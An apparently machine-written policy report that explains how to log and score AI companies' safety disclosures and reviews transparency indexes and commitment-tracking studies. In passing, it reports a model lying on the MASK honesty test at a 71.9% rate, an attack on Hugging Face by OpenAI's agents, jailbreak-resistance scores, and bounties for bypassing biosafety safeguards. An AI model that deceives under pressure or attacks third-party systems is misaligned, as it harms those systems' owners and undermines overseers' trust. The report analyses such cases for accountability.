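| Partial | Something appeared, but required content is missing |
| Redacted with a reason | The company marked what it cut and explained why |
| Refused with a reason | The company said it would not disclose, and explained why |
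| No answer | The deadline passed and the company neither disclosed nor declined |
| Not asked | No duty covers the item and nobody has asked the company for it |
| Not applicable | A duty exists, but its terms exclude this company, model or event |
| Withdrawn | The company cancelled the promise or removed the document |

Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was late and short on detail. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote an AI governance expert who called it "meager". An entry can be coded as both late and partial, but it should count only once in any total. A simple rule is to count such entries as partial, with the length of the delay (22 days for the Gemini card) recorded in a separate field.

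A refusal counts even if the company gives no reason, and the recorder can write "none given" in the explanation field. If a company misses a public legal deadline without comment, "no answer" is correct even if nobody wrote to ask, because the law already required the company to disclose. If the document appears later, the recorder adds a new line with the code "late" and keeps the old one.

Some entries should have no code yet. For example, the deadline for hiring auditors under the White House Accord is 31 December 2026. Confidential reports to regulators should also have no code, because an outsider usually can't tell whether a company filed one. "Not asked" would be wrong, since the law requires these reports, and any other code would be a guess. The same goes for documents that nobody has searched for properly. The recorder can write "unknown" for such entries and leave them out of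 the totals.

### Refusal and silence

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. In a TechCrunch report reproduced by AllSides (2025), a spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". According to Nolan, OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

Because OpenAI gave a reason, outsiders can test it. The White House commitments that OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If OpenAI is right that GPT-4.1 was not more powerful than that frontier, the duty did not apply to the model and should be coded "not applicable". The request for a safety report is a separate entry, coded "refused with a reason". OpenAI later released some safety results when it brought the model to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that these included a score of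 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), lower than the scores of o3 and GPT-4o-mini. The recorder should add these results under their own date and keep the original refusal, because the later release does not count as disclosure on time.

xAI's Grok 4 came out without a card three months later, on 9 July 2025, the release date in Microsoft's model catalogue. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked xAI whether a card existed or would appear and got no reply. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, wrote on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. The right code on 17 July, when Nolan's article appeared, was "no answer".

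xAI eventually published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which reports that the model beat human experts on two tests of practical biology knowledge. A safety report should make this kind of finding public promptly. The card is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", so the delay was at most 42 days. It may have been shorter, since xAI could have posted an earlier version after Nolan's article.

A log that merged refusal and silence would have recorded only that both OpenAI and xAI had no card in July 2025. OpenAI had made a decision and given reasons that others could dispute. xAI's silence could have meant that it had no card, was still writing one, or had ignored a journalist. Merging the two also discourages companies from replying, because a company that explains a refusal will probably attract criticism of its reasons and has little to gain if the log treats silence no more severely.

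When a reply answers one question and ignores another, each needs its own entry. Google's statement in April 2025 addressed the missing model card but ignored the question of whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 28 April, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card without identifying them, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the rapid development of AI. Google told Nolan on 29 August that the UK AI Security Institute was among the testers. This answer came more than four months late, covered only the British institute, and didn't include the dates of the testing.

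The recorder also needs evidence that a company had a fair chance to reply. The recorder can get this by writing to a contact address that the company publishes, keeping a copy of the message, allowing a fixed period such as ten working days, and sending one reminder. A news report that a company "did not respond" is weaker evidence, because journalists may allow only a few hours.

### One framework, two deadlines

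Under the Seoul commitments, xAI was due to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. It released a draft that month. Çelebi reports that it then missed its own deadline of 10 May for the final version. The final framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August.

The final framework was 191 days late by the Seoul deadline and 102 days late by xAI's own. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, wrote that the framework came six months after the company's "self-imposed deadline", but she seems to have combined the two deadlines. The original duty should stay open, coded "partial" from February, when the draft appeared, until August, when the code changes to "late". Replacing the February deadline with the May one would have let xAI shorten its recorded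 delay by three months just by promising a new date.

xAI's disclosures became more regular afterwards. It replaced the framework with a version dated 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect, and in that version xAI (2025) stated that it complied with the law. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has an exact date, 7 April 2026. To code it, the recorder would also need to establish when the public first got access to the model.

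### The wording at the time

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL) and required stricter protections at higher levels. The company promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4 as originally promised.

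Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was getting close to the next level, and these were still missing. Anthropic did not mention dropping the promise in its main list of policy changes, but it did in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

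The 2023 promise should be coded as "withdrawn", and dated October 2024 if Anthropic's account is correct. Someone who had kept only the 2023 text would have recorded a breach in May 2025 and missed the revision, while someone who had kept only the May 2025 text would have found no promise to check. The log should therefore include both versions. It should also note how prominently the company announced the change, since Anthropic disclosed it where few readers would look.

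A safety framework can also change within days of a model's release. OpenAI updated its framework on 15 April 2025, the day after it launched GPT-4.1. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said before the update that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Anyone who judged GPT-4.1 by the framework on OpenAI's website later that week would have used a version published after the model's launch.

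In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds, arguing that its competitors would carry on anyway. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "enormous" pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, but didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. That is a serious argument for changing a bad commitment, but the record should still list it as "withdrawn". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes Anthropic as having repeatedly removed safety commitments. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pause commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities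 grow*.

Dropping the promise did not necessarily breach California's law. According to Gallagher, Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duty just before the law took effect. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and notes that it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Anyone recording changes to a company's policies therefore has to establish which policy is meant to comply with the law before interpreting a change to either.

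### Alleged breaches in 2026

OpenAI made its disclosure on time but still faced the first public allegation of a breach of California's SB 53. In early February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered a requirement in OpenAI's safety framework for safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the release would be illegal if the allegation is correct.

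*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied the violation. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. It concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the framework ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

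OpenAI set out its interpretation in the model's system card. The log should record the card as "on time" and put the allegation in a linked note with the disputed clause, OpenAI's reply and the attorney general's position. Without that note, "on time" would look like a finding that OpenAI had obeyed the law. A "breach" code would be just as misleading while no court or regulator has ruled. If OpenAI's explanation only clarified the framework, no further duty followed, but if it materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which would be a separate entry.

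Gallagher describes a similar problem at xAI. The company's August 2025 framework set a 50% limit on how often a model could lie on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher reasonably objects that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it acts as an agent. Outsiders could notice the conflict because the score was published, but a log that counted only disclosures would record the publication as openness and omit the limit.

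In another case, Google's answers changed. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", and The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

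Google had now said that the tests existed but had not shown the results, so the request's status is "partial". A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model. This is plausible, but the log should label it as an inference from the timing.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would be logged as "not applicable". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The log could record OpenAI's disclosure in a separate column for voluntary disclosures, to avoid implying that the law required it.

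### From codes to a percentage

Suppose a company has ten duties in a year. It meets six in full and on time, one late, and one only partly. It refuses one with a reason and doesn't answer the last. Its compliance rate depends on what counts as success and which duties are counted in the total.

| Rule | Calculation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Only full and timely disclosure counts | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
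| Late disclosure also counts | 7 ÷ 10 | 70% |
| Late and partial disclosure count | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| Only full and timely disclosure counts; refusal and silence dropped | 6 ÷ 8 | 75% |
| Late and partial disclosure count; refusal and silence dropped | 8 ÷ 8 | 100% |

The company's conduct is the same in every row. A company could truthfully advertise 100% while a critic truthfully reported 60%.

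Dropping the refusal and the silence is the least defensible choice. Researchers can sometimes leave out missing data safely, as when a few questionnaires get lost in the post, because the loss is unrelated to the answers. Here the company decides what is missing, and it may be withholding the information because it is unfavourable. If refusals and silence are dropped and only full and timely disclosure counts, the company could raise its score from 75% (6 ÷ 8) to 100% (6 ÷ 6) by refusing to produce the late document and the partial one.

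The recorder should exclude duties that don't apply from both the numerator and the denominator. If the same company had two further duties that didn't apply and the recorder counted them as met, strict compliance would rise from 60% to 67% (8 ÷ 12) without any new disclosure. The recorder should also count withdrawn promises separately. Otherwise the company could raise its rate from 60% to 75% (6 ÷ 8) by cancelling the two promises it was about to break.

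The recorder should choose the scoring rule before coding and publish the number of entries under each code, so that others can recalculate the result. For example, "six of ten on time and in full, one late, one partial, one refused, one unanswered" is only slightly longer than a percentage. These counts still give every duty the same weight, even though a missing incident report may matter far more than a missing list of supported languages.

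### Who keeps such records

Several groups maintain parts of such a record. In May 2024, AI Lab Watch announced a page of companies' commitments. Its author asked readers to point out omissions and intended to keep it up to date, which is a lot of work for one person. The Midas Project followed in February 2025 with a tracker for the Seoul commitments. In its press release (EIN Presswire, 2025), the group said that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, "failed to live up to every component" of their promise. This must mean that they missed at least one component, not all of them, because Meta had already published a framework. Coding each component separately would have avoided the ambiguity. The group now also runs Watchtower, a dashboard of changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations.

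ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* compares what AI companies and their leaders have said with what they did later, including lobbying. The collection is useful for finding cases, but ControlAI campaigns on AI risk and selects examples of inconsistency, so the collection can't show how often companies kept their word.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published policies. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies made the original Seoul commitments and four joined later. Two of the 12, Magic and NVIDIA, are not among the names in the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), so 10 of the 16 original signatories, or 63%, had published a policy. Dividing all 12 by 16 would overstate the share at 75%.

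AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, labels its copy of the Seoul text with the date it was collected, 22 September 2024, and a warning that the text may have changed since. Every archived document should have a similar date and warning. AGORA's label also describes the commitments as proposed and "not yet enacted or otherwise finalized", which is misleading because companies had already made these voluntary promises.

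Some companies make changes easier to record by listing the versions of their policies. Google DeepMind gives dates for four versions of its safety framework, from May 2024 to April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the company published the latest version, 3.1, without a press release, unlike the earlier three. Anyone relying on announcements would have missed it. Checking each company's policy pages on the same day each week, or using software that detects changes, is more reliable.

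The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models is a good template for individual entries. It sets out each question, what OpenAI disclosed, the passage in the system card and the score. For example, OpenAI scored 0 on how it acquires its training data, even though it named several sources. Readers who find this harsh can use the quoted passage to dispute it.

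### Did companies keep their White House promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of one set of promises. It scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments, seven in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024. The commitments covered eight areas, including adversarial testing, model weight security, watermarking, and public reports on models.

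Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the original text. They searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool, and didn't use leaks or news reports. A company got 1 point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it met it, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

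The two scorers agreed in 363 cases, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but about half the final scores were 1, so two people giving 1s at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments, such as a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams.

| Company | Score |
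|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The mean score was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so its low score partly reflects a late start.

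Adobe's listed score of 36.7% is probably wrong. The individual scores average 52.5%, which is lower than the reported mean, but a score of 50.0% for Adobe would reproduce both that mean and the reported average for the September group. The paper also gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The 17% figure matches the company scores. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, and Amazon and Google must have met one each because they scored above zero but below those three. That makes 8 points out of 48, or 17%. Neither discrepancy affects the main findings, and readers can check the other figures because Wang and colleagues released all 480 scores with their reasons and sources.

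The highest average, 92.2%, was for watermarking and related ways of marking AI-generated content. Half the companies didn't make audio or visual models, so the commitment didn't apply to them, but they still got the points. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84%, which is still good. Using the "not applicable" code for the others would have prevented the inflated average.

A score of 0 is also hard to interpret because it covers both companies that published too little and companies for which the search found nothing. Wang and colleagues didn't ask the companies for missing evidence, so many of the zeros would be recorded as "not asked" in the scheme above. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company could have protected its weights well without describing how. The study is strong evidence of what companies had publicly documented by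 the end of 2024, but weaker evidence of whether they kept their promises.

Wang and colleagues recount that MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, and that all but Inflection replied. Asking companies directly can bring out information that a search would miss, but it relies on them to describe their own conduct fairly.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. They also suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report listing what they did to fulfil each part. For the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, that report would be due on 29 March 2027.

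## What do the transparency indexes measure, and what have they found?

The study of White House promises scored each company once, but two larger scorecards are published repeatedly, so readers can track a company over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers what companies make public. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people adapt for many products. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, experts grade companies' safety practices.

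### How the transparency index works

The transparency index began in October 2023. The third edition took about a year to produce, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the process:

1. The team writes 100 yes-or-no indicators, each with notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it. In 2025, 34 covered what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered its distribution and use.
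2. The team contacts companies and agrees with each participant on one flagship model to score.
3. The company has four weeks to write a report addressing every indicator. If an important company doesn't take part, the team compiles a report from public sources.
4. Two team members independently score each indicator 1 or 0, then discuss any disagreements.
5. The company sees its scores and has a week to send a first response, which can include corrections or new disclosures.
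6. The team publishes the final scores, out of 100, along with the reports.

In 2025 the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, which is about three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement was much higher than in the White House study, probably because the indicators are more specific than the promises were. During the response stage, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

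Participation fell from 14 of the 19 companies contacted in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025. The seven that submitted reports in 2025 were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team compiled reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, though Anthropic and Mistral had written their own the year before. Among the companies left out, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Stability AI didn't reply, while Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and others declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

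For the six companies that submitted nothing, the team searched both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found for 8. Using either method alone would have wrongly given companies a zero on many indicators. Companies could correct any wrong zeros that remained, but only if they replied.

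One of the lead authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this and states that the scores were final by then.

### The scores

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). More than half the indicators were new in 2025, so the 2024 and 2025 scores aren't on the same scale.

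| Company | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | About 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | About 18 |
| Midjourney, xAI | 14 each |

The paper also gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but 46 and about 31 fit the published averages. Mistral's figure follows from the same averages.

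Most of the large frontier developers are in the middle of the index. The five Frontier Model Forum members it covers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored between about 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Their disclosures are also similar. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators.

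These companies lose many of their points for disclosing little about what goes into their models. OpenAI and Anthropic scored at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources, while IBM scored all 34. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits and competition as reasons for secrecy, but argue that IBM's result shows companies have a choice. That is partly true, but IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so it probably disclosed less valuable secrets than OpenAI would have.

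### What the index found about outside assessment

Only a few of the 100 indicators concern outside scrutiny. Several of these cover reproducibility, which in this index means the company has released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat a test. Another covers "safe harbour", the protection of good-faith researchers from legal action. They need it because trying to break a model's safeguards can violate its terms of use.

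| What the company discloses | Which companies met the indicator in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| The outside parties that evaluated the model before release | IBM, Writer |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk evaluations | IBM |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability evaluations | AI21 Labs, IBM |
| Code and prompts for repeating its tests of safeguards | None |
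| Its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers | IBM did; Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI did not; subtotals don't settle the other eight |
| How outside researchers can get free use of the model | Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Writer |

The entry for evaluation before release is inferred from the subtotals. Nine companies scored at least one point on the five risk indicators, and all nine listed the risks they had considered. Anthropic and OpenAI each got three points, for listing these risks, publishing a risk evaluation and naming the evaluators they hired, so neither got a point for evaluation before release. The company Writer got two points but published no qualifying risk evaluation and named no hired evaluators, so its second point must be for evaluation before release.

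OpenAI scored zero on this indicator even though METR and Apollo Research both tested the scored model, o3, before its release. OpenAI's disclosure probably didn't meet the criteria in the indicator's detailed notes. Google's zero for naming hired evaluators is easier to interpret, because its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't name the outside testers.

The total score is a poor guide to outside assessment or to safety disclosures generally. OpenAI scored 35 and got the point for publishing a risk evaluation, while Writer scored 72 without getting that point. The individual indicators are a better guide to audits.

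The index has also led companies to disclose some new information. Most companies in the White House study had published nothing relevant about how they protected their model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies met an indicator on this, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to new disclosures that companies made while taking part.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The Institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey about information that companies rarely publish, such as the terms given to outside testers.

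Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It published the evidence and some of the experts' comments, but not their individual grades.

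Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had responded to earlier editions.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
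| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The Institute's text doesn't always match its table. One passage gives OpenAI an overall C+, but a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI scored 2.28. The text also puts OpenAI first in risk assessment, where the table gives three companies a C+. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the weakest domain, and the table shows no company scoring above a D+ in it.

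For risk assessment, the grading guide describes a B as including "limited external review", a C as "little external input" and a D as no external review. By that standard, even the three leading companies had allowed fairly little outside review.

The information-sharing grade covers more than information sharing. One of its ten indicators is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can be open about its models and still oppose such a ban. Because the experts chose their own weights, outsiders can't work out how much these indicators affected the grades.

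### Independent review and external testing

The experts worked from grading sheets that summarised the evidence on each indicator. One indicator is whether a company had independent experts check its dangerous-capability evaluations and how it interpreted them. The entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned".

This entry is too harsh on Anthropic if read as a verdict on the whole company. By June 2026 METR had published its three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but those reviews concerned earlier models, and the grading sheet covers only Claude Opus 4.7. One expert wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". "No independent audit" is defensible, because METR's reviews fell short of a full audit, but "minimal external footprint" is hard to reconcile with three published reviews.

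The sheets contain more about external testing before release. Four companies reported some:

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, the British and American government institutes, and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Scale AI, Deloitte and others |
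| Deepest access | Early version, with chain of thought | Helpful-only version; chain of thought where needed | Model with safety filters off | Helpful-only version |
| Longest continuous access | Not given | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not given |
| Timing | Not given | After broad internal use began | Not given | Before broad internal use began |
| Publication | By testers after company review; company summary | By testers after company review; OpenAI has final say on its system card | Company summary; Google DeepMind has final say | Not given |

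Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests. The sheets contain no information on external testing for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, so a disclosure record should list these four as "unknown".

Anthropic has the highest overall grade but, of the four companies in the table, answered the fewest survey questions about external testing. It named its tester and described the publication terms, but left blank the questions about testers' independence and how much time they had for testing. OpenAI answered every question in that section, including some where its answers were unfavorable to it.

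No tester had more than three weeks of continuous access at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, less than the 20 working days required for Access Level 1.

OpenAI also said that outsiders finished their tests only after its staff were using GPT-5.5 widely. Such tests can protect the public, but they come too late to prevent harm from use inside the company, such as the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks after the evidence cut-off. The Institute's text describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the timing of its external tests, but Meta's survey response also says when its tests took place.

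The survey asked about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company, but the answers did not keep to that definition. OpenAI listed six organisations and said that three of them, METR and the two government institutes, had no financial ties to it, but it did not say this of the other three. It offers to pay all its assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. METR had decided not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked capacity, so its listing is not evidence that it tested the model.

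Meta's list is harder to defend because it includes Scale AI, a data company. Wan and colleagues mention Meta's "major acquisition" of Scale AI in the previous year. Scale AI may have tested Muse Spark competently, but Meta shouldn't have offered it as an example of a tester without financial ties. Meta gave no details about its testers' independence, and the grading sheet simply lists Scale AI with the others.

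Google DeepMind's survey response contains another discrepancy. When asked whether it had released the same version of the model that it tested, the company selected the answer saying that it had made further changes and described them all in its documentation. It then added that the changes were "very minor" and that the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card didn't mention them. The grading sheet includes the selected answer but not this comment, although the experts also received the full survey responses.

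Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, are another form of scrutiny. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a new way of getting past its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar discovery. Both require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. xAI's programme covers ordinary security flaws but excludes the model's behaviour. The Future of Life Institute praises Meta because its bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the grading sheet describes Meta's programme as restricted to privacy and security issues.

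### What each index can and cannot see

A company earns a point in the transparency index by making a fact public, whether or not the fact is reassuring. It can get a point for saying it lacks some information, such as the energy used in training, if it names the supplier that has it. It gets the point for naming the evaluators it hired regardless of how much access they had. This narrow approach lets readers look up the disclosure behind each point and dispute the score.

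The Future of Life Institute's experts can also judge whether a test was any good. For instance, they criticised xAI for having no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. But a reader can't trace a grade back to particular evidence, because each expert chooses the weights and the individual grades are confidential.

The experts also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, has to assume official reports are truthful, and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral's F for risk assessment could mean that it does little testing or that it publishes little about its testing. Relying on disclosure can also help a company that writes persuasively about weak tests, although experts are more likely to notice the weakness than someone checking whether a document exists.

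Neither edition covers the main developments of autumn 2026. The transparency index scored companies' flagship models as of May 2025, and the safety index's evidence ends before OpenAI and Anthropic promised embedded assessments. The scores therefore cannot be used to compare METR's access at the two companies.

### Other scorecards

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. The ratings cover how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds, what safeguards it plans, and who is responsible for them. SaferAI last updated the ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. SaferAI rates written policies, so a company could score well for a framework that its staff do not follow.

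Zach Stein-Perlman runs two further projects, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, which examine how companies try to prevent catastrophes and how well they support their safety claims. The Institute lists both as last updated in September 2025. That month, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a comparison of companies' reports under a voluntary G7 scheme. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had submitted reports by the time of the Summer 2026 safety index. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

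These scorecards are not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks, evidence supplied by SaferAI, and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. If a company ranks first on several scorecards, the rankings may reflect the same judgement about the same documents.

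## Why is it hard to compare companies' transparency?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average score fell 17 points in 2025. This was partly because the industry became more secretive, but about two-thirds of the fall came from a change in which companies the index covered. Similar problems affect almost any comparison of transparency between companies, or of one company's transparency over several years.

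### A yardstick that moves

Nine companies appear in both editions. Wan and colleagues give exact changes for eight of them, which average out at a fall of just under 6 points, and describe the fall of the ninth, AI21 Labs, as slight. The nine averaged 49 in 2025, so they must have averaged about 55 the year before. These figures split the fall into three steps:

| Companies included | Average score | Change from the row above |
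|---|---|---|
| All 14 scored in 2024 | 58 | |
| The nine that stayed, in 2024 | About 55 | About −3 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49 | About −6 |
| All 13 scored in 2025 | 41 | About −8 |

The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22. Their arrival lowered the average more than anything the other nine did.

Even the 6-point drop doesn't reflect only a loss of openness, because the team replaced or revised most of the indicators. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and only 9 were unchanged. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each kind. Stanford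 CRFM made the indicators stricter overall so that disclosures would be useful, but as a result a score of 50 in 2025 may reflect more openness than a score of 55 in 2024.

Between 2024 and 2025, IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, while OpenAI's fell by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. The gap between IBM and Meta grew from 4 points to 64. A stricter test doesn't explain why scores moved in opposite directions. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second-last in 2025. Rankings within a fixed group are better evidence than scores, since every company in the group faced the same questions in a given year.

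The clearest evidence comes from facts that companies disclosed for one model and withheld for a newer one. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens), the computing power it had used, and its energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta had said it trained on 16,000 processors of a particular type, but for its newer model it gave the type and the total hours but not the number of processors. Wan and colleagues also list Mistral, whose earlier model had downloadable weights and whose 2025 model did not, though this is more a change in the company's product than in its disclosure.

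Some of the decline is therefore real, but these cases don't show how much, because Wan and colleagues give them as examples and don't count every case.

### Who fills in the form

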